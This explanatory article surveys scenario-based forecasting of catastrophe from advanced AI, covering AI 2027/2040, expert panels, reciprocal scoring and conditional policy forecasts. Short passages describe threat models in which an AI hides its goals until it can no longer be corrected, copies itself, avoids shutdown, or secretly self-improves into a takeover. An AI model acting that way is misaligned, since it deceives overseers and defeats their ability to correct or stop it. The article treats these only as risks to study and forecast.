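# Multi-scenario forecasting of advanced AI and the conditions for avoiding catastrophe

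## Scenarios, forecasts and plans

In multi-scenario forecasting, people describe several ways events could unfold, instead of predicting one, and examine which decisions lead to which outcomes. Oil companies, defence planners and climate researchers used it long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers fear that AI systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and they use scenarios to work out what separates futures with such a catastrophe from futures without one.

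### Four kinds of statement about the future

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, with or without a probability. This broad definition covers four things that look alike but need different tests. A forecast states what will probably happen, ideally with a number. An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, and its writers may not say how likely it is. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given that another event occurs or a government adopts some policy. A normative scenario describes what should happen and then predicts what would follow.

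This division adapts one from *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006), which sorts scenario studies by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. It groups plain forecasts and "what-if" studies under the first question. Separating the two is useful for policy because only what-if studies bear directly on a decision.

A forecast can take the form of a story. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrated the approach of superhuman AI period by period, with one ending in which companies race and another in which they slow down. They aimed to predict accurately and made no recommendations. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later, as happens when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

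The AI Futures Project's next large work, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a normative scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* recommends the agreement without predicting it, but presents the agreement's consequences as predictions. A critic can therefore think the agreement would work but has no chance of adoption, or that it might well be adopted but would fail. A drawback of this form is that readers often cannot tell whether a given detail is included because the group wants it or because the group thinks nothing better is attainable.

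### The events in question

Compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, appears in most forecasts because people can measure it. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, which are multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the compute behind leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They rate such trends among the most robust signals in the field and specific dates for AI milestones among the least robust.

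Two of those milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, come up often. AGI usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would result if AI did the research that improves AI. Each better system would speed up the research that produces the next, and years of progress might take only months or weeks. Researchers disagree about how fast this would happen. Sarma and colleagues report that some expect progress to accelerate inside the laboratories before outsiders notice much, while others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow it, so that a decade or more might pass between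 AI that fully automates research and superintelligence.

Takeoff is the period between AI that automates AI research and AI able to overpower humanity, but writers disagree about when it starts and ends, so two people who both predict a three-year takeoff may be predicting different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. The researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Tom Davidson, in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured from the point where AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point where it could do all of them.

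In a misaligned takeover, humans lose control to AI systems whose goals are not what people intended. Trial and error may give little protection against this. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a system that understands its own situation might hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so people would discover the failure too late to correct it (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

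"Catastrophe" is the least settled term. Katzke's *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024) counts extinction, permanent human disempowerment and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes, but not a massive cyberattack that civilisation would survive. Lesser disasters still belong in the analysis because they can weaken a society's ability to respond to the larger danger, or improve it by serving as a warning. *AI 2040* treats extinction and global dictatorship as the outcomes to avoid. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, lists three severe risks: misaligned takeover, war arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. Someone who counts dictatorship as a catastrophe will give a higher probability of catastrophe than someone who counts only extinction, even if they agree on how likely each outcome is. Comparing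 probabilities from different sources therefore requires checking which outcomes each one counts.

### Why one forecast is not enough

Forecasters predicting the arrival of AI that surpasses people cannot test their methods on past cases, as weather forecasters can with thousands of past days. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past events, but Katzke observes that there are no earlier civilisations whose successes and failures with advanced AI could be counted. AGI is also a one-time event, so nobody can score forecasters on it in advance, and skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it.

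Experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but gave the full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116. Part of the difference arises because replacing workers takes longer than building the machines, but much of it seems to come from how the questions were worded. Even when they share definitions, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Averaging their forecasts can produce a date that hardly anyone believes. For example, if half the experts expect a technology in five years and half in thirty-five, a plan based on the twenty-year average suits neither forecast.

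The future also depends on choices that governments and companies have yet to make. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that probability. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they describe. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were steadily improving became a target that the semiconductor industry planned around, and a widely believed forecast that two countries will race could likewise push them into racing.

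Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Their review synthesises existing work and adds no new forecasting data. Language models drafted most of it, and the four researchers checked it. The conclusion rests on the argument, which seems sound, that governments can prepare for several futures without waiting for a consensus that may never come.

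### Where scenario planning comes from

The American strategist Herman Kahn is usually credited with developing scenario planning in the 1960s, though Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of it in France at the same time. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the American school came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French school focused on what should happen.

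In 1965 the oil company Royal Dutch Shell introduced a computer system to plan its cash flow six years ahead and assigned an employee, Ted Newland, to think about the long term. The computer system got a good deal wrong, and Shell closed it in the early 1970s. Meanwhile, Newland and his colleague Pierre Wack wrote scenarios, stories about the business environment that had to be plausible and carried no probabilities. Their 1971 and 1972 scenarios described power shifting from oil consumers to producing countries, which would then cut production. In 1973 the team judged business as usual implausible, and an embargo and a world energy crisis followed within months.

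The number of scenarios affected how people used them. Shell began with sets of six or seven and cut them to three, but managers then tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 two became the norm. The planners also avoided labelling one future good and another bad because they believed executives learn little from either extreme, but *AI 2040* deliberately departs from this practice.

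It is harder to say how much the method achieved. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both once worked for Shell, report that its top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s. One success in 1973 cannot show that scenario planners generally anticipate events better than other people, and Shell's planners did not claim to predict. In *Ghost in a Shell*, the historian Jenny Andersson proposes that Shell used scenarios strategically, to answer claims that oil was a limited resource with images of a market full of innovation and sustainable solutions. Scenarios can be used to persuade as well as to inquire, so readers of AI scenarios have reason to ask who wrote them and why.

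Climate researchers built a more quantitative version, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which feature in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment. Each pathway is a narrative of how societies might develop up to 2100, with figures for population, urbanisation and income per head. Modellers combine a pathway with different climate policies and calculate the resulting greenhouse gas emissions. Because the pathways don't include climate policies themselves, modellers can try the same policy in several worlds.

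### Katzke's case for scenarios and theories of victory

Corin Katzke argued for bringing these methods into AI governance in a 2024 essay on scenario planning, written for the research group Convergence Analysis. According to the essay, policymakers lack a reliable picture of the future because experts and forecasters disagree, but they can still ask how each policy would fare across several plausible futures.

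The scenarios come from what Katzke calls strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that matter for the choice, such as when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make it safe. Three possible values for each of those two give a grid of nine scenarios. Studying timing and difficulty separately would miss how they interact. Taken alone, a late arrival looks better than an early one because it leaves more time to prepare, but if safety turns out to be easy, an early arrival might be preferable because the benefits come sooner.

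Scenario planning still requires judgments about probability. Few policies work in every scenario, so choosing between policies that succeed in different scenarios means judging which scenarios are more likely. Katzke accepts this and presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, one that can show forecasters which questions are worth their effort. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that scenario planning avoids the forecasting problem.

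Much of the literature on AI risk consists of threat models, which describe how things go wrong. In the Convergence Analysis essay *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), Katzke and Justin Bullock call instead for a theory of victory, an account of how humanity avoids catastrophe. Such a theory combines an endgame, a lasting state in which existential risk from AI is negligible, with a plausible strategy for reaching it. Katzke and Bullock borrow the term from warfare and argue that aiming at one good outcome is easier than avoiding many bad ones.

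An endgame has to keep the total risk of catastrophe low indefinitely. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, because the chance of surviving all hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the risk began at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2% however long one waited. Nuclear deterrence fails this test because it protects the world only as long as the nuclear powers behave rationally. An endgame should also leave people free to decide later what future they want. A strategy has to tell somebody what to do, so hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier stops AI does not qualify.

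Convergence Analysis discusses three candidate theories of victory without choosing between them. An international moratorium would stop AI development beyond some threshold, which would take unprecedented coordination against strong incentives to defect. An "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce safety, could lock in any mistake its builders made. Defensive acceleration would keep protective uses of AI ahead of harmful ones, but private incentives may not favour this, and nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a technology will help protective uses more than harmful ones. Given the uncertainty, Katzke and Bullock expect a good theory to be a set of conditional plans, for example with one endgame if safety proves easy and another if it proves hard. *AI 2040* in effect sets out a theory of victory year by year.

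### Adding up the scenarios

A simple formula connects scenarios to the overall risk:

**P(catastrophe) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe given scenario)**

P stands for probability. One multiplies each scenario's chance of happening by the chance of catastrophe if it does, then adds up the products. The numbers below are invented.

| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance of catastrophe within it | Contribution |
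|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| One country slows down alone | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| International agreement | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 28% |

A policy can change the probability of a scenario or the chance of catastrophe within it. Suppose diplomacy moves 20 points of probability from the race to the agreement, leaving the race at 30% and the agreement at 40%. The total risk falls from 28% to 12 + 6 + 4 = 22%. Safety research could achieve the same reduction without diplomacy by cutting the chance of catastrophe within a race from 40% to 28%, which gives 14 + 6 + 2 = 22%. Doing both lowers the total to 18.4%. The combined reduction is 9.6 points rather than 12 because making a race safer lowers the total less when a race is less likely.

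One policy can also push the two factors in opposite directions. If the safety research reassured governments enough to shift 10 percentage points of probability from the agreement to the race, the total would be 23.8%, and nearly a third of the benefit would be lost.

The sum is valid only if the scenarios are exclusive, so that no two can both come true, and exhaustive, so that one of them must. Overlapping scenarios count some futures twice, and gaps leave some out. Many published sets meet neither condition, because their makers had another purpose. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios ranging from a new slump in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, chosen as plausible, diverse and thought-provoking starting points for policy planning. Assigning probabilities to those five and adding them up would misuse them. The plans in AI Futures Project's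 work come closer to meeting the conditions, since they correspond to the main ways the United States could respond, but a government could mix two plans or switch between them. Adding a scenario for "anything else" closes the gaps, but nobody can say much about what that scenario would involve.

A long, detailed scenario has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so a useful estimate has to cover a family of similar futures. In the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2040* gives a 5–20% chance to Plan A, its verified international slowdown, "or something like it", and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. Plan A futures would therefore contribute between 0.75 and 3 percentage points to the overall risk, and the rest would come from futures without such an agreement. If the chance of catastrophe in those other futures were 50%, a figure assumed for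 illustration, raising the probability of Plan A from 5% to 20% would lower the overall risk from about 48% to 43%.

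## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Adding up risk across scenarios requires a chance of catastrophe for each one. Nobody can measure that chance, so analysts rely on people's judgement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several widely varying estimates of the chance that AI brings disaster. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10–20% but adds that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. These people did not all answer the same question, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree.

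### How researchers elicit probabilities

Expert elicitation collects such judgements in a more orderly way. Organisers put the same precisely worded question to every member of a chosen panel and ask for a number and the reasons behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for AI since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Not all of them answer every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

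Panel members give one probability for a yes-or-no event and several values that express their uncertainty about a quantity. In 2025, experts forecast what share of American working hours generative AI would assist by 2030. The median expert gave a middle value of 18% and a low value of 9%, with a 75% chance that the true share would be higher than 9%.

Organisers usually report the median answer because a few extreme answers barely affect it. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% but the average is 11.3%. But reporting only the median hides the 50% answer. Medians for a set of mutually exclusive scenarios also may not add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues switch to averages for those questions.

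Some organisers let panel members learn from each other. In a Delphi study, members do this anonymously, so they can correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever has the most status. Other organisers pay members for accuracy, which works for forecasts of next month's oil price but not for forecasts about the year 2100.

### Forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

In LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today, within five years. They considered two scenarios for AI progress by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical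 tasks.

Assuming slow progress, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, but few people can judge a probability as small as 0.08% with any precision.

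Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, with some expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

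Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also estimated a 15% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe on the larger scale from any cause, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

An overall estimate also depends on the chance of each scenario. In 2025, experts on the panel gave an average of 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If the risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is about 4% to 8%. This is only a rough illustration, since it mixes averages with medians and combines surveys taken about a year apart.

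*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a critique from November 2025, pointed out that the Institute had reported the 23% and 28% as probabilities, when respondents had predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The two can differ, because someone who is sure that progress will fall between "moderate" and "rapid" might expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" while thinking it impossible that most would. The Institute accepted the point and revised its report, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The critic also thought that even the slow scenario described a very capable AI, which would make "slow" a misleading label.

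The probabilities experts gave each scenario are probably out of date as well. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94% by that September. Experts who have seen this result would presumably give rapid progress more than 23%, which would raise the overall estimate of catastrophe even if their views of the danger within each scenario stayed the same.

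### Twenty-four risks in the MIT study

The LEAP forecasts cover catastrophe as a whole, while *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 separate risks. Their team at the research group MIT FutureTech recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw the distribution of answers and each other's anonymous reasons, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Experts rated only risks within their declared expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

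For every risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments.

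Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table shows average probabilities for some of the highest-rated risks, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-copying | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
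| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%. The experts thought that AI developers and governments were mainly responsible for reducing the risks, and that users and the general public were most exposed to them.

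These percentages cannot be added to get a total risk, because the categories overlap (an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits two of them) and one disaster could trigger several others. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. They also kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

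The gap between the MIT study's 21.5% and LEAP's 1% by 2030 under rapid progress is little evidence that the two panels disagree, partly because they define catastrophe differently. The MIT study counts one million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, while LEAP requires about 800 million deaths. The MIT figures are also averages, which a minority of very worried experts can pull upward, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

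### Reciprocal scoring

A prize for accuracy encourages careful forecasts, but organisers cannot award one for a forecast about 2100 until 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed instead that organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize. Someone who believes the other group is careful and competent has good reason to research the question and submit an honest best guess, since a careful group should arrive at about the same answer.

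This method can fail because forecasters can match each other without making an effort. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all make no effort and say zero. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too in order to match her. The method therefore needs at least some forecasters whom everyone trusts to make an effort.

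A simple model shows why honesty pays. Let θ be the true answer, f a person's forecast and f̄ the average of the others' forecasts. The person's payoff is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α is how much the person cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of effort e, which buys more precise information. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

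f = (α × expected θ + π × expected f̄) / (α + π)

A forecaster's best forecast is a weighted average of what they expect the truth to be and what they expect other forecasters to say. If everyone's information is unbiased, these two expectations are equal, so the forecaster reports their own estimate. A larger prize makes effort more worthwhile.

This method depends on the forecasters being unbiased. If they all share a mistaken assumption about AI, each expects the others to make the same mistake, and the prize gives nobody a reason to correct it. A forecaster who sees the mistake could lose money by saying so.

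Karger and colleagues suggest remedies for other weaknesses. A forecaster might leave out a fact that the other group probably doesn't know, so the researchers recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, about 0.5%. To discourage laziness, they suggest prizes for well-argued reasons, and to prevent friends from coordinating their answers, they suggest anonymous teams.

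They also tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast the weather, oil prices, COVID-19 cases and other quantities about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a lottery that ignored accuracy. On the main measure, the two prizes produced almost identical results, and both beat the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the prize for accuracy did slightly better. So the method can motivate people about as well as scoring them against real outcomes, at least over a month, but the experiment could not test it over 80 years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that even if the method improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive.

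### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, discussed them in teams, and competed for prizes that rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The tournament and LEAP both defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so their median forecasts for AI can be compared.

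| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are similar to the 2022 superforecasters' if the LEAP experts assume slow progress, and to the 2022 AI experts' if they assume rapid progress. This suggests that the two 2022 groups disagreed partly about how capable AI would become. The tournament offers some support, since its superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. But the LEAP and 2022 panels contained different people, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

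The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000. Four months of argument hardly changed these estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

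Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, gave a more practical explanation. He said the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as more hype without looking at it closely. Both explanations may be partly right. A smaller project soon afterwards avoided the first problem by covering fewer questions.

### Eight weeks on one disagreement

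In April and May 2023 the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

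Concerned and skeptical participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. During the debate, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the debate.

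Participants in such projects often change their views little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated. The 22 forecasters could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain why their views moved so little.

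The groups then searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. The organisers calculated that an answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

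The organisers gave an example of a fairly useful crux. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, which they consider 80% likely, their estimate rises slightly to 29.7%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%, as it must be for anyone who reasons consistently.

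Events up to 2030 account for little of the disagreement between skeptics and concerned participants. The two groups also differed over how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These views rested on different starting points. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out less intelligent ones.

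Skeptics and concerned participants gave much closer estimates when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The median skeptic then gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Much of their disagreement was about when the harm would come and whether it would amount to extinction or collapse, rather than whether AI is dangerous.

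### Selection, framing and definitions

People who agree to spend months thinking about human extinction are probably not typical of their profession. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The MIT researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Saeri and colleagues accept that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, but defend choosing specialists by arguing that generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart.

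LEAP's organisers sought out prominent people in several professions to address this problem. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than experts. This makes it less likely that the results reflect the views of one profession, but people who agree to join a forecasting panel may still differ from colleagues who decline.

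Wording can matter even more than selection. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. One version asked for percentages and the other for odds such as "1 in 1,000", and the examples of familiar risks also differed, so either difference could be responsible. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an Institute employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but the public's answers differed by a factor of 750,000, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still matter for a 1% estimate. The tournament's background material also gave the experts an anchor by listing seven earlier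 estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

LEAP, the tournament and the adversarial collaboration define catastrophe too narrowly to include an AI that permanently took control of the world but left billions of people alive. Many people would consider that a catastrophe. A commentator who otherwise shared the concerned group's views thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The Institute's staff answered that they had wanted a broader definition but could not find a satisfactory test for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and that their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger. A forecast needs an outcome that people can later recognise, and permanent loss of control may be hard to recognise even after it has happened.

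### Using the estimates

Across LEAP's questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty, so an official who could identify the best expert on the panel would still face a great deal of doubt. The effect of faster progress seems more reliable than any single percentage, because two panels with different members, one in 2022 and one in 2026, both judged more capable AI to be more dangerous.

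The accuracy of these estimates is hard to check. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and waiting a few years will not help much. Suppose one person gives catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 0.08%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 99.92%, a difference too small to show whose forecast was better. Accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't show whose estimates to trust either, because *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

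Some decisions do not require a precise estimate of the risk. One participant in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response, because both are far too high. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who put extinction from AI below 1% still gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks. This reasoning seems right for measures with small downsides, but it fails for those with large ones. For example, a policy might halve the risk but do as much harm as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe. If the risk is 20%, the policy removes ten points and is well worth adopting, but if the risk is 0.12%, it removes 0.06 points and does far more harm than good.

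## Forecasts of what a policy would change

A government deciding whether a policy is worth its drawbacks needs to know how likely catastrophe is with and without it. Forecasters can estimate both probabilities, but the difference between them is not necessarily the policy's effect, because a world that adopts the policy may also differ in other ways from one that doesn't.

### The AI Pathways workshop

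In spring 2023, shortly after the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, it held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways with the online forecasting platform Metaculus. About 20 people took part, in teams that each combined technical and policy experts with at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters.

The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. In one, society stops AI at roughly the level of GPT-4 or GPT-5 and enforces the limit by law. In another, an international organisation controls the only superintelligence. In a third, competing companies hand more and more decisions to AI until, almost unnoticed, the human population starts to fall. In the last, a company secretly lets an AI system improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030. Experts named developments, or "indicators", that would push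 the world towards each scenario. The organisers ranked the indicators with the experts, looked for policies relevant to the top twenty or so, and wrote forecasting questions.

For some questions, respondents estimated how likely a policy was if an event did or did not happen first, such as a "warning shot" (an alarming but limited accident). For others, they estimated how likely a development was if a government did or did not adopt a policy. The table shows the median answers.

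| Forecast | Condition | If not | If so |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on training compute by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 10% | 30% |
| AI agents that recursively improve themselves | API restrictions | 90% | 67% |
| AI agents that recursively improve themselves | Both API restrictions and export controls | 90% | 60% |
| More than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 | Limits on compute | 51% | 68% |

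Participants were most hopeful about API restrictions and export controls, but gave only a 7% chance that API restrictions would be adopted by 2027 and a 5% chance that both would be. They worried that tools such as Auto-GPT, which wrap a language model in software that lets it plan and act, might improve themselves by rewriting that software. API restrictions would stop models from calling themselves in this way through an API, a channel one program uses to send requests to another. The export controls would forbid anyone in the United States to openly release a model above a set level of power.

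They expected limits on compute to leave more companies at the frontier, since the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more compute. That could intensify the race, but the group that studied the question thought the benefit of slower progress would outweigh that risk.

On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned against treating the numbers as authoritative. The condition in the first row, a "moderate catastrophe", meant a disaster that leads a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants thought one was 80% likely by 2030. Because the definition includes a political reaction, it applies only in worlds where governments are already alarmed, so the rise from 10% to 30% may overstate the effect of an accident alone.

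Several of the deadlines have passed. The United States set no limit on training compute by 2025. Participants gave a 15% chance to mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026, but President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Participants gave a 45% chance to an open-source model matching GPT-4 by 2027, and developers released openly available models that did so in 2024.

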